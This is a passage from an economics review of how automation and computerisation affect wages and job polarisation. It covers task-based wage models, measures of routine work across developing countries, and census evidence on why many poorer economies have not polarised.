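|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | $20 | 40 | $19 | $19.60 |
| After | 40 | $19 | 60 | $18 | $18.40 |

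The average falls by $1.20, of which $1.00 comes from both jobs now paying $1 less. The other 20 cents, or 17 per cent of the fall, comes from the 20 people who moved to a job that pays $1 less than clerical work. In the real data, moves to worse occupations and industries made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. For people without a degree, routine jobs paid hardly more than manual ones, so moving from one to the other lowered their pay only slightly. Most of the loss came from crowding. People who could not get routine jobs competed for the remaining ones and for manual work, which held down pay in both.

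This finding undermines the usual explanation that workers lose because they move from good jobs to bad ones. It also conflicts with Autor and Dorn, who found that service workers' wages grew faster in routine-heavy places. Bosquet and colleagues found that pay in manual services fell there too. Their data start a decade earlier and exclude part-time and part-year workers, but nobody has shown which difference matters. The selection problem may also affect their estimate of pay within occupations. They adjusted wages for age, sex and race, but if the ablest clerks in a town became managers, the average wage of the remaining clerks would fall even without crowding.

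Wage gaps within an occupation can also be related to tasks. The newspaper job advertisements that Atalay and colleagues collected suggest that changes in tasks within the same job title account for much of the growth in earnings inequality.

### Following groups instead of occupations

Some economists now measure technology's effects on groups that people can't easily leave, because people change occupations in response to technology. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and compared the groups' wages in 1980 and 2016. With this method, a group's losses include those of members who changed jobs, and its average hours worked fall when members stop working.

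The method builds on a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. They counted a group of workers as exposed to automation if its members had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. They attributed 50 to 70 per cent of changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to the losses of exposed groups. The later study also includes the creation of new tasks.

The wage equation extends the logic of the three-skill model, in which a group that does a third of all tasks receives a third of all spending. Leaving aside competition between groups for the moment, and holding the size of each group fixed, we can write it as:

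change in wage of group g = (1/λ) × (Y + S_g + N_g − A_g)

All changes are approximate percentages. The terms are as follows:

- **Y** is the growth in total output. This is the productivity effect: cheaper production makes the economy richer, and it spends more on every group's work.
- **S_g** is the change in demand caused by shifts between industries. It is positive for nurses' assistants if spending moves from cars to health care.
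- **N_g** is the amount of new tasks that the group gains, as a percentage of its existing tasks. This is the new-task effect.
- **A_g** is the percentage of its tasks that the group loses to machines. This is the displacement effect.
- **λ** is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At λ = 1, firms spend a fixed share of their budget on each task. A lower λ makes wages react more strongly to every term in the brackets.

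Suppose λ is 1 and two groups, clerks and cleaners, are equally large. Machines take over 10 per cent of the clerks' tasks, new tasks add 3 per cent, and output grows by 2 per cent. The clerks' wage changes by 2 + 3 − 10, a fall of 5 per cent. The cleaners lose no tasks to machines, so their wage rises by 2 per cent.

If the two groups compete, a shock to one also affects the other. The propagation matrix, which records these spillovers, might assign each group 70 per cent of its own shock and 30 per cent of the other's. The clerks' wage then falls by 2.9 per cent (0.7 × −5 + 0.3 × 2), and the cleaners' wage falls by 0.1 per cent (0.3 × −5 + 0.7 × 2). Competition from clerks turns the cleaners' 2 per cent gain into a small loss, which is the kind of crowding that Bosquet and colleagues found.

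A better drill makes a builder faster at drilling, but if customers want only a limited number of holes, builders as a group may end up earning less. A new task, such as programming a newly invented machine, gives workers another kind of work to sell, and in the model it always raises their wages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that people work with "augmenting", because the word then covers both better tools and new tasks.

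To estimate the effects, they related each group's change in wages and hours to its lost and new tasks:

| | Relative wage | Hours worked per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks lost to automation | −12% | −8.2% |
| 10% more tasks from new work | +8.5% | +26% |

On these figures, a group that lost a tenth of its tasks to machines and gained as many new ones would end up with relative pay about 3.5 per cent lower and hours about 18 per cent higher. In the data, automation is linked mostly to changes in wages, and new work mostly to changes in employment.

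Together, lost and new tasks account for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in wages between groups and 53 to 68 per cent of the changes in employment. Measures of technology that simply makes skilled workers more productive account for no more than a few percentage points of the wage changes. In the canonical model, this kind of technology explains much of the growth in the college premium.

The estimates are reduced-form, meaning they come from comparing groups directly rather than solving the whole model, so they cannot show how any group's real wage changed. If one group lost 20 per cent of its tasks and another lost none, the first group's wage should have grown by about 24 percentage points less. Its real wage would then have risen by 6 per cent if the unaffected group's rose by 30 per cent, but fallen by 14 per cent if the unaffected group's rose by only 10 per cent. The regression fits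 both cases equally well because the productivity effect raises all wages together and is absorbed by the constant.

The comparison also leaves out most of the ripple effects. In the example of clerks and cleaners, competition spreads the same total wage loss more widely, which narrows the wage gap between them from 7 percentage points to 2.8. A researcher who saw only the narrower gap would wrongly think that automation had done less harm.

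The figures also don't explain differences in pay within a group, for example between two native-born white women of the same age with the same degree. The close fit across 500 groups is only a correlation. Men without college degrees in heavily automated industries were also more likely to be union members, so weaker unions could have caused some of the pay loss that the estimates attribute to automation.

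To estimate real wages, Acemoglu and colleagues return to the full model. They estimate the propagation matrix from the data but take the elasticities of substitution between tasks and between industries from other studies. Their real-wage estimates therefore depend on those elasticities, unlike the relative figures.

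## What people do at work in developing countries

Clerks and factory workers made up a large part of the American and European workforce when computers spread through offices there, but this was not the case in most developing countries. Das and Hilgenstock (2018) report in *The Exposure to Routinization* that middle-skill occupations averaged 39 per cent of employment in rich countries in the early 1990s and 25 per cent in developing countries, where the share ranged from 3 to 76 per cent. They cite an International Labour Organization estimate that about 40 per cent of workers in developing countries are in the primary sector, which is mostly farming.

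Many of the others work for themselves or in a family business, with no contract, pension or payroll record. Economists call this informal work. In the task models, an employer compares a worker's wage with the price of a machine, but someone who sells tomatoes from a mat has no employer and keeps no ledger for software to take over. A supermarket with electronic tills may still take the seller's customers. The seller will then probably keep selling but earn less, which leaves employment shares unchanged.

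Informal work also affects where displaced workers go. Many American women who lost routine work left the labour force, but a dismissed clerk in a country without unemployment benefit may have to start selling things on the street within weeks. This adds to low-paid employment even if demand for street sellers hasn't risen.

Informality makes wage rankings less reliable too. Wage surveys cover employees, so a researcher who ranks jobs by pay must either leave out most farmers and street sellers or assume they earn as much as the few who do the same work for a wage.

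### The same loss on three charts

Suppose three invented economies have the same four groups of jobs, and the groups rank in the same order by pay in each.

| Jobs, from worst to best paid | Poor economy | Middle-income economy | Rich economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work | 62% | 30% | 2% |
| Street selling, labouring and services | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| Clerical and factory work | 10% | 22% | 30% |
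| Managerial, professional and technical work | 6% | 16% | 35% |

In the rich economy, 35 per cent of workers earn less than clerks and factory workers and 35 per cent earn more, so routine jobs are in the middle. In the poor economy, 84 per cent of workers earn less than clerks and factory workers. A clerk there is among the best-paid fifth of workers, even though the job has the same rank among occupations.

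Suppose computers reduce the routine share by four percentage points in each economy. Two points go to street selling, labouring and services, and two to managerial, professional and technical work. To draw the chart, we divide each economy's workers into fifths by base-year pay and spread each occupational group's gain or loss evenly over its members. The top fifth of the poor economy, for example, contains all the routine and professional workers and 4 of the 22 points in the selling and services group. It loses 4 points of routine work and gains 2 points of professional work and 0.4 of selling and services.

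| Fifth of the wage ranking | Poor economy | Middle-income economy | Rich economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid | 0 | 0 | +1.1 |
| Second | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Third | 0 | +1.3 | −2.7 |
| Fourth | +1.6 | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| Best-paid | −1.6 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

Only the rich economy produces the familiar U shape. In the middle-income economy, the dip moves up to the second-best-paid fifth. In the poor economy, the best-paid fifth shrinks while the fifth below it grows. A researcher who found no U there might wrongly conclude that computers had replaced no workers.

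In practice, people would also be leaving farms, which could completely hide the loss of routine jobs. If another ten points of employment moved from farm work to selling and services in the poor economy, the best-paid fifth would gain 0.2 points instead of losing 1.6, because it would include a few of the new sellers' jobs.

### A street seller with American scores

Most developing countries have no equivalent of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles or O*NET, so researchers have usually used American task scores. This assumes that a clerk in Nairobi does the same tasks as one in Chicago. The task models give a reason to doubt this, since employers in them divide up work according to the skills and machines available.

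In *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019) found that when American occupation scores were used for Bolivia, Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico, clerical, sales and service workers implausibly appeared to do less routine work than managers and professionals. Many people in these countries are street sellers or work in basic services. Such occupations involve a lot of interaction in the United States, but may involve much less in poorer countries.

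An example with invented scores from 1 to 10 shows how two occupations can swap ranks. The index is the log of the routine score minus the log of the average of the analytic and interactive scores.

| Job | Routine | Analytic | Interactive | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street seller, American scores | 2 | 3 | 7 | −0.92 |
| Clerk, American scores | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Street seller, local scores | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
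| Clerk, local scores | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |

A clerk's work is more routine than a street seller's on American scores, but less routine on local scores. The error from using American scores grows with the share of workers in the misjudged job. If 30 per cent of a country's workers are street sellers and 5 per cent are clerks, the average index across the two groups is −0.69 on American scores and 1.24 on local ones.

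### Asking workers in 47 countries

Lewandowski and colleagues measured tasks locally by combining surveys of individual workers in 47 countries, from Kenya and Ghana to Norway and Singapore. Thirty-seven surveys came from an OECD programme on adult skills, nine came from a World Bank programme in poorer countries, and one covered six large Chinese cities. The World Bank and Chinese surveys were urban, so the researchers left skilled farm workers out of every country's figures.

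They then searched for the combination of survey questions that best reproduced the O*NET scores of American occupations. Work counted as more routine if the worker could not change the order of tasks, filled in forms at least once a month and never gave presentations. It counted as analytic if it involved solving problems, programming, or reading news or professional journals at least monthly, and as interactive if it involved supervising people or giving presentations. The index combines these scores with the formula in the example above. Zero is the American average, and one unit is a standard deviation among American workers. The index leaves out manual work because the only usable survey question about it could not separate routine from non-routine tasks.

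Across American occupations, the survey measures correlated moderately with O*NET's for routine tasks (0.55) and more strongly for analytic tasks (0.77). More seriously, some of the survey questions measure literacy as much as routine work. A potter who cannot read a newspaper gets a lower analytic score and therefore a higher routine index, although the potter's work is no easier to automate. A street seller's survey score may be high for the same reason. American scores misrepresent the seller's work, but the survey scores don't establish that a computer could do it.

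The averages for each group of countries differ widely.

| | Low- and middle-income | Less rich high-income | Richest | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine index | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Workers who use a computer | 36% | 59% | 76% | 75% |
| Workers at the lowest literacy level | 49% | 18% | 13% | 14% |

Part of the difference in the index between countries occurs within occupations. Managers, professionals, technicians, and sales and service workers all do more routine work in poorer countries. For managers, the standard deviation between countries is 0.28, while professionals' work is only 0.19 more routine than managers' once the researchers allow for education and other characteristics. A manager's country can therefore matter more to how routine the work is than whether someone is a manager or a professional.

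The pattern is less regular in less skilled jobs. The work of machine operators and craft workers is most routine in middle-income countries, while how routine clerks' work is has no clear relationship with national income. A single correction to the American scores, such as adding 0.3 for every job in a poor country, would therefore not work.

### Computers, schooling and supply chains

Lewandowski and colleagues related each worker's index to four possible influences: technology, skills, globalisation and the mix of industries. They measured technology by the share of workers in the same country and sector who use a computer, and skills by education, a literacy test, age and sex. They measured globalisation mainly by the foreign share of the value of a sector's output, which is high where workers assemble imported parts. The next table shows the percentage of the variation between countries'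 average scores that they attributed to each influence.

| Workers | Technology | Skills | Globalisation | Industry mix | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3 | 27.6 | 12.4 | −23.2 | 58.1 |
| High-skill occupations | 39.6 | 10.5 | 6.5 | −6.5 | 50.1 |
| Middle-skill occupations | 29.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | −17.3 | 23.6 |
| Low-skill occupations | 24.8 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 33.1 |

A negative figure means that the industry mix predicts differences in the opposite direction from those observed. For instance, some poorer countries have a smaller share of workers in manufacturing than rich ones, which on its own would make their work less routine. Skills matter far more for all workers together than within any one group, probably because schooling mainly determines how many people get into high-skill occupations. Skills contribute nearly as much as technology to the gap between low-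 and middle-income countries and the United States.

In poorer countries, workers in sectors whose supply chains have more foreign content do more routine work, especially in low-skill jobs. This link weakens as national income rises and disappears at about the US level. The pattern fits the theory that rich countries send routine tasks abroad and poorer ones specialise in them.

Routine work appears to change little when a sector first adopts computers. In sectors where fewer than about 40 per cent of workers use a computer, computer use has almost no relationship with the routine index. Above that level, the index falls as computer use rises. In China, 50 per cent of urban workers use a computer, 25 percentage points fewer than in the United States, and this gap accounts for about 40 per cent of the difference in the two groups' routine scores. The average for low- and middle-income countries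 is 36 per cent, so many of them are still in the range where more computers would make little difference.

These are correlations at one point in time, and firms with more analytic work may buy more computers. The link is also partly built into the index, because programming, which requires a computer, counts as an analytic activity.

### Who does the world's routine work

Surveys of this kind did not exist for several of the largest developing countries, including India. In *The Global Distribution of Routine and Non-Routine Work*, Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2020) estimated how the routine index of each occupation varied with national income, internet use, schooling and involvement in supply chains, then used these relationships to predict scores for countries without surveys. Their analysis covered 87 countries with more than 2.5 billion workers, about three-quarters of the world's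 total, and this time included farm workers.

Their follow-up, *Global Divergence in the De-Routinisation of Jobs* (Lewandowski, Park and Schotte, 2022), breaks down the gap in how routine work is between poorer countries and the richest ones. On average, 40 per cent of the gap is because the same occupations are more routine in poorer countries. For the low- and lower-middle-income group, another 11 per cent is because the occupations that are more routine there also employ more people. The remaining half comes from the mix of occupations. In the earlier study of 47 countries, the mix accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, but that study did not cover farmers, whose numbers differ more between rich and poor countries than those of most other groups.

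The estimated share of non-routine work done in low- and middle-income countries depends on whether jobs are given local or American scores. Lewandowski and colleagues called a job non-routine if it was in the least routine quarter of all jobs in the sample. In 2017, high-income countries had 24 per cent of the workers but, by local scores, 53 per cent of the non-routine workers. By American scores, most non-routine workers were in low- and middle-income countries, because every manager and professional gets the same score as an American one. Those countries had almost 90 per cent of the most routine quarter of jobs by local scores and 80 per cent by American scores.

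The trends also differ. With American scores, average routine intensity fell at a similar pace in rich and poor countries between 2000 and 2017. With local scores, it fell steeply in high-income countries and barely changed in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so the gap between the two groups grew by about 10 per cent. When the researchers also let the tasks within each occupation change over time, the gap grew by 40 per cent. This second figure is much less certain because each country had collected its survey only once. The researchers therefore had to assume that an occupation changes as a country develops in the same way that it differs between rich and poor countries today.

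The sample also leaves out nine countries poorer than Kenya, because the researchers had no survey from a country that poor to base predictions on. There is therefore the least evidence on the countries where farming and informal work are most common.

### Measuring five kinds of task separately

An index that subtracts other kinds of task from routine tasks can be high because a job contains a lot of routine work or because it contains very little of anything else. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, measured each kind of task separately. They used data on 33 countries from the OECD surveys and nine from the World Bank surveys, and excluded farm workers.

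Caunedo and colleagues avoided comparing the answers to most questions directly, because the two surveys offered different response scales and many people in poorer countries had given no answer. In Ghana, 63 per cent of answers to the questions about reading were missing. The question about using a computer at work was identical in both surveys, and almost everyone answered it. The researchers therefore estimated how each kind of task was related to computer use in the OECD surveys, and used that relationship to predict tasks from computer use in the nine poorer countries. The predictions correlated strongly with most of the answers people had given. But these countries' scores will leave out any difference in tasks that is unrelated to computer use.

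Work in countries with 2.7 times the income per head (one unit on a logarithmic scale) was more intensive in analytic tasks by 0.46 of a standard deviation and in interactive tasks by 0.51. It was less intensive in routine manual tasks by 0.42 and in routine cognitive tasks by 0.25. Differences within occupations contributed somewhat more to these gaps than the mix of occupations did, except for routine cognitive tasks. Differences within occupations accounted for 0.27 of the 0.46 gap in analytic tasks, and the mix of occupations accounted for 0.19.

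Routine cognitive tasks are the most important exception for computerisation, since they include the record-keeping and calculation that software does best. Caunedo and colleagues found no clear difference between richer and poorer countries in how much of this work people in the same occupation do, but poorer countries had more people in occupations that involve a lot of it. Much of the high routine index of managers and professionals in poor countries may therefore reflect a lack of analytic work rather than an abundance of work that a computer could do.

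Their results also limit how far the example of the street seller and the clerk applies. Broad occupational groups ranked almost the same on each kind of task in poor and rich countries, with correlations above 0.95. Lewandowski and colleagues had compared survey scores with O*NET scores for more detailed occupations, and found correlations of only 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest countries, against 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest. Both findings can be true if most reversals are between detailed occupations within the same broad group. Caunedo and colleagues' method may also preserve the ranking by design, because it applies the same relationship between computers and tasks to every occupation. In their data, the differences in ranking for analytic, interactive and routine cognitive tasks come from sales and elementary occupations, which include street sellers.

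The studies disagree about whether work has changed more slowly in poor countries. The 87-country study reports that it has, but Caunedo and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2015, employment moved away from routine occupations by similar amounts in nearly all countries, regardless of income. Their data start later, and they used different scores and excluded farming. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

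### Low exposure, then a rise

Das and Hilgenstock reached a third result, that the average job in developing countries had become more routine. They took Autor and Dorn's routine scores for 330 American occupations, averaged them within nine broad groups and rescaled the averages so that the mean was zero. A country's "exposure to routinization" is the average of these nine scores, weighted by the share of its workers in each group. It measures how much routine work a country's jobs contain, not the probability that a machine will take them over.

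The index is based on American scores. Das and Hilgenstock defend this by arguing that babysitting is inherently hard to automate and assembly work inherently easy, in any country. That is a fair assumption about tasks, but the scores are for occupations, and the surveys show that the same occupation can involve different tasks.

Das and Hilgenstock had data on 160 countries, some from as early as 1960, and based their main analysis on about 85 countries since 1990. Exposure in the early 1990s averaged 0.20 in rich countries and −0.34 in developing ones. Clerks had the highest score of the nine occupational groups and skilled farm workers the lowest, so countries with many farmers had low exposure. By about 2015, the average had fallen by 0.11 in rich countries and risen by 0.20 in developing ones. They attribute the rise in developing countries to workers leaving farming and routine tasks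 arriving from abroad.

The low starting point depends heavily on the score for farming. An American farmer runs a business and drives complex machinery, which makes the job look non-routine. In the surveys behind the 87-country study, farm work was more routine in poorer countries. A smallholder with a hoe may neither manage a business nor drive machinery, though weeding between irregular rows is still hard to automate.

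The score given to farm work also affects how much exposure rises. Suppose farm work scores −1.5, factory work +1 and all other work zero. A country with 60 per cent of its workers on farms and 10 per cent in factories has an exposure of −0.80. If ten percentage points of employment move from farms to factories, exposure rises to −0.55. If those workers become street sellers instead, exposure still rises to −0.65, although nobody has taken a routine job.

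Das and Hilgenstock's own figures suggest that something like this happened. In developing countries, the median change in the share of skilled farm workers was a fall of 11 percentage points, and the median change for service and sales workers was a rise of 9. The three groups with the highest routine scores hardly moved. The median change was zero for clerks, +1 for machine operators and −2 for craft workers. (Medians are safer than averages here, because the data include a fall of 197 percentage points in one country's share of farm workers, which is impossible.)

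Das and Hilgenstock infer from the rise in exposure that the risk of future polarisation has grown, but they do not expect it soon. The price of investment goods relative to other goods fell by about 15 per cent in rich countries after 1990 but rose by about 13 per cent in developing ones, so firms there had less reason to replace people with machines. Preliminary projections for large emerging economies suggested that the pressure would build over ten to twenty years. That forecast holds only if a country has many routine jobs for machines to take, and it does not gain these when its farmers become shopkeepers and waiters.

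## Whether developing countries have polarised, and why many have not

Measures of exposure describe which jobs computers could affect. To find out whether the middle of the job market has shrunk, economists have to follow employment over time, as they did in the United States and Europe. *Is There Job Polarization in Developing Economies?* (Martins-Neto, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) reviews such studies of developing and emerging economies and concludes that polarisation there is just beginning.

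### Fifteen tests

The review, which is also a chapter of Neto's doctoral thesis, *Essays on technology adoption and the labor market* (2024), lists 21 studies. Six of them compare the tasks people do in rich and poor countries. The other 15 test for polarisation, and their results vary with the number of countries they cover.

| Studies | Found polarisation | Mixed result | Found none |
|---|---|---|---|
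| Ten that cover several countries | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five that cover one country | 2 (Egypt, India) | 2 (Brazil, China) | 1 (China) |

An average over many countries can hide a few that polarised. Researchers may also be more likely to study a single country when its share of middle-skill jobs already seems to be shrinking.

Helmy (2015) found that middle-skilled occupations in Egypt lost 5.9 percentage points of employment share between 2000 and 2009, while low-skilled ones gained 4.5 points and high-skilled ones 1.4. Sarkar (2019) found that employment in India shifted towards skilled occupations between 1984 and 1994 and then polarised in the following periods, when occupations at the 40th percentile of the skill ranking shrank by almost 20 per cent.

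In Central and Eastern Europe, by contrast, Hardy and colleagues (2016) found that routine cognitive work grew in six of the ten countries they studied, held steady in two and fell in two. Nchor and Rozmahel (2020) later found that middle-skilled employment in the region fell, but with little of the growth in low-skilled employment that is typical of polarisation.

### Nine occupations in the censuses

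In the broadest test, *Are Automation and Trade Polarizing Developing Country Labor Markets, Too?* (2016), Maloney and Molina used about 210 population censuses from 13 advanced economies and more than 60 developing ones. For each of nine occupational groups, they estimated how far its share of employment after 2000 differed from its earlier average in the same country. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

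| Occupations | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and legislators | +2.9 | +0.5* |
| Professionals | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| Technicians | +6.3 | +2.3 |
| Clerks | −1.0* | +0.9* |
| Craft workers | −3.6 | −0.7* |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −4.5* | +0.6* |
| Service and market sales workers | +0.9 | +5.2 |
| Elementary occupations | −0.7* | +1.2* |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | −4.8 | −11.4 |

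The combined employment share of clerks, craft workers and machine operators fell by about 9 percentage points in the advanced economies and rose by about 1 in the developing ones. However, this test would barely detect polarisation even in the advanced economies, where other studies have established it. There, elementary occupations did not grow, and the fall in machine operators is within sampling error. Nine broad occupational groups are probably too few to show a U-shaped pattern.

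Maloney and Molina also charted 21 developing countries one by one. Vietnam plainly did not polarise. Companies such as Samsung and Intel had set up production there, and between 1999 and 2009 the number of machine operators and assemblers grew faster than every other group except professionals. Indonesia is the clearest case on the other side, because the number of operators there fell between 1995 and 2005 while technicians, service workers and elementary occupations all grew. In Brazil and Mexico, operators were still increasing in the 2000s, but more slowly than most other groups. (In the version that Maloney and Molina published in 2019, the exceptions are Mexico and China.)

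Maloney and Molina's census charts show machine operators' share of employment rising in Egypt between 1996 and 2006 and in India up to 2004. This conflicts with the two studies that found polarisation most clearly, Helmy's and Sarkar's. Those studies measured the whole middle of the skill ranking, while Maloney and Molina relied mainly on machine operators. The middle can shrink because its other occupations lose jobs, even while factories hire more operators.

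### Fewer routine jobs but no U

In the same year, the World Bank reached the opposite conclusion to Maloney and Molina. Its *Labor market polarization in developing countries* reports that the routine share of employment fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year in developing countries between roughly 1995 and 2012, compared with 0.59 points in rich ones. It names China, Ethiopia and Mongolia as exceptions. Martins-Neto and colleagues nevertheless list the World Bank's 2016 report among the studies that found no polarisation.

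Das and Hilgenstock object that the World Bank counted everyone in groups such as clerks and machine operators as routine workers. Some machine operators, such as those on railways, have lower routine scores than some professionals, such as pharmacists, so the count may overstate how many routine jobs disappeared. The criticism is fair, but their own main index gives each of nine broad occupational groups a single score, so it also misses differences within groups.

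Even a correct count of routine jobs would not show whether a country's labour market has polarised. In Latin America, Beylis and colleagues (2020) found that demand for routine manual work fell in all 11 countries they studied between 2000 and 2014 and that non-routine work grew, but the labour markets did not polarise. Gasparini and colleagues (2021) found the same for the region's six largest economies, including Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Messina and colleagues (2016) saw signs of polarisation only in Chile, while jobs in the middle of the wage ranking grew in Brazil, Mexico and Peru. Firpo and colleagues (2021) found that wages in Brazil polarised but employment did not.

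Individual workers in Brazil still lost out. Neto compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or firm closures with similar workers who did not. Those from routine occupations lost more pay and stayed out of work longer than others who lost their jobs, and the losses were largest for older and long-serving employees. Routine workers were also more likely to change occupation, and those who stayed in the same one took larger pay cuts. These results suggest that demand for routine work had weakened, although import competition could have contributed as well as computers.

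### Eleven countries with one method

These studies are hard to compare because they use different data and rankings. Gradín, Lewandowski and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks, Skills, and Institutions*, therefore had specialists apply a common method to 11 countries: Ghana, South Africa, Tunisia, Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. They fitted a curve relating each occupation's growth to its initial average earnings, as Goos and Manning had done for Britain, and did so separately for roughly the 2000s and the 2010s.

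Employment growth was U-shaped in three countries in the 2000s. The next table compares the shape of employment growth with the change in the average routine task intensity of jobs, for the eight countries where that average clearly rose or fell.

| Employment growth in the 2000s | Work became less routine | Work became more routine |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | Indonesia | Bangladesh, China |
| Inverted U | Brazil, Peru | – |
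| Neither | Ghana | Chile, Tunisia |

Only Indonesia fits both predictions of the routine hypothesis, that routine work declines and that middle-paid occupations grow more slowly than low-paid and high-paid ones. Bangladesh and China also polarised, but routine work was growing there, so the replacement of routine workers is unlikely to have been the cause. In Brazil and Peru, routine work declined but middle-paid occupations grew fastest.

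In the 2010s, employment polarised in Brazil, India and Peru, and work became less routine in most of the 11 countries, which looks more like the American experience. But changes in employment were related to occupations' routine scores in only a few countries. In several countries, earnings grew fastest in the more routine occupations, the opposite of what falling demand for routine work would produce. Polarisation did not necessarily widen pay gaps, since earnings inequality fell in India and Peru over the decade.

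A policy brief accompanying the book *Tasks, skills, and institutions* (Gradín, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that moves from low-skilled to middle-skilled jobs were more common than polarisation in developing countries, mainly because people were leaving agriculture.

How researchers count farm workers can determine whether a country appears to have polarised. The World Bank reports that routine occupations in China grew from 19 to 27 per cent of employment between 2000 and 2010, as farming mechanised and people moved into other work. Ge and colleagues (2021), using Chinese census data, found that the share of employment in routine manual occupations fell by 25 percentage points between 1990 and 2015. The two studies must be counting different jobs, and farm work is probably the difference, because few other kinds of work employed enough people to shrink by so much. Fleisher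 and colleagues (2018) found that unskilled work and self-employment were replacing middle-skilled jobs in China's local labour markets.

### When a machine costs more than the people

The simplest explanation for why many developing countries have not polarised is that their wages are low. Suppose a machine costs $60,000, lasts five years, needs $3,000 a year for power and repairs, and does the routine work of two people. Ignoring interest, it costs $15,000 a year, or $7,500 for each worker it replaces, so a firm gains from buying it only if those workers each earn more than that.

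| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wage of a routine worker | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Wages saved each year | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Power and repairs | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Net saving each year | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| Time needed to recover the price | 20 years | about 1 year |

The machine pays for itself in about a year in the rich country, but in the poor country it wears out 15 years before it could. A manager in the poor country who keeps two clerks and a paper ledger is therefore making a sensible decision, and better information about technology would not change it.

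This obstacle weakens over time. If wages in the poor country grow by 6 per cent a year, they pass $7,500 after about 16 years. If the machine also gets 10 per cent cheaper every year, it becomes worth buying after about seven years.

Maloney and Molina report that in China's car industry, too, the time a welding robot took to pay for itself fell from 5.3 years in 2010 to 1.7 years in 2015. Robots were getting cheaper, and the Chinese government was subsidising them, partly to raise the quality of exports.

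The break-even wage is higher for small firms. If a workshop has only enough work to use the machine half the time, the machine replaces one person instead of two, and the break-even wage doubles to $15,000. Neto's thesis offers some evidence that scale affects adoption. After Brazilian firms started to export, they became more likely to adopt specialised management software and software that monitors quality. Larger sales could explain this, but so could foreign customers who insist on higher standards.

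Wages also affect whether employers replace routine workers within rich countries. Martins-Neto and colleagues cite an American study by Lordan and Neumark (2018), which found that minimum wage increases made employers more likely to replace people in routine occupations. The World Bank found that only about a third of the urban jobs it sampled in developing countries used any information or communication technology, and gave low wages as one reason why investing in this technology brings lower returns there.

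### People who can run the machines

A machine that is cheap enough may still need a technician, a trained operator and a manager who knows what to do with it. Comin and Hobijn (2004) found that, for more than 20 technologies across rich countries, the population's education and skills mattered more than anything else for how quickly a country adopted them. Nicoletti and colleagues (2020) found that firms in 25 European economies adopted less digital technology where managers were weaker and fewer workers had computer skills. These findings suggest that weak skills and management are a larger obstacle in poor countries, but both studies cover richer countries and do not measure the obstacle in poor ones.

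Poor infrastructure, like a lack of orders, raises the cost of each hour a machine works. Ghana, for example, rationed electricity in the years after 2013. If power cuts stop the machine in the example for a quarter of its working time, and the firm has to pay people to do the work in those hours, the machine saves the wages of 1.5 workers instead of two, and the break-even wage rises from $7,500 to $10,000.

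Comin and Mestieri (2013), cited by Das and Hilgenstock, found that the delay before a new technology first reaches poor countries has shrunk rapidly, but that the gap in how widely people then use it has grown. Das and Hilgenstock mention poor information, weak property rights and a shortage of suppliers as possible reasons for the wider gap. When a country has only one or two dealers in a machine, an inland firm may pay far more than the price at the port.

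A technology can polarise national employment only when many firms use it. A few banks in the capital can computerise their back offices without visibly changing the number of clerks in the country.

### Where the farm workers went

The number of routine jobs can also hold steady because people leaving farms take routine jobs as fast as machines eliminate them. Das and Hilgenstock support this idea with regressions for about 80 countries. Among developing countries, routine exposure rose most in those whose economies moved furthest away from agriculture. But their index rises when a farmer becomes a shopkeeper, so it cannot show that farm workers took routine jobs.

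Census figures suggest that, on balance, most developing countries did not polarise. Farm occupations' share of employment in these countries fell by 11.4 percentage points after 2000, while the combined share of clerks, craft workers and machine operators rose by less than one point. The share of service and sales workers rose by 5.2 points.

Routine jobs may still have declined as a share of employment outside farming. Suppose 45 per cent of a country's workers start on farms and 25 per cent in clerical, craft and machine jobs. Routine jobs then make up 45 per cent of non-farm employment. If the country follows the average changes in the census data, farming falls to about 34 per cent of all workers and routine jobs rise to about 26 per cent, but the routine share of non-farm employment drops to 39 per cent. A large decline in routine work therefore appears only when farmers are left out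 of the count.

Of the 11 countries that Gradín and colleagues compared, only China had a manufacturing boom large enough to move a substantial share of its workers into middle-skilled occupations. In India, low-skilled workers who left farming mostly became construction labourers. In Ghana, agriculture fell from 56 to 47 per cent of employment between 2005/06 and 2012/13, but manufacturing also fell, from 11 to 8 per cent. Construction, mining, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants grew instead, often through informal jobs.

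Other changes can also hide a U-shaped pattern. In the 2000s, high prices for minerals and other commodities increased demand for low-skilled workers in many Latin American and African countries, and this may have outweighed any effect of computers. The timing in Brazil and Peru fits this explanation, since middle-paid occupations grew fastest during the boom and employment polarised in the following decade. However, minimum wages, schooling and public spending also changed over this period.

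Developing countries also have younger populations, so they have less demand for carers. That demand probably added low-paid jobs in Britain and the United States, so a developing country could lose as many routine jobs as Britain and still polarise less.

### Routine work from abroad

Offshoring removes middle-wage jobs from rich countries but can add them in the countries that receive the work, at least where routine jobs pay middling wages there.

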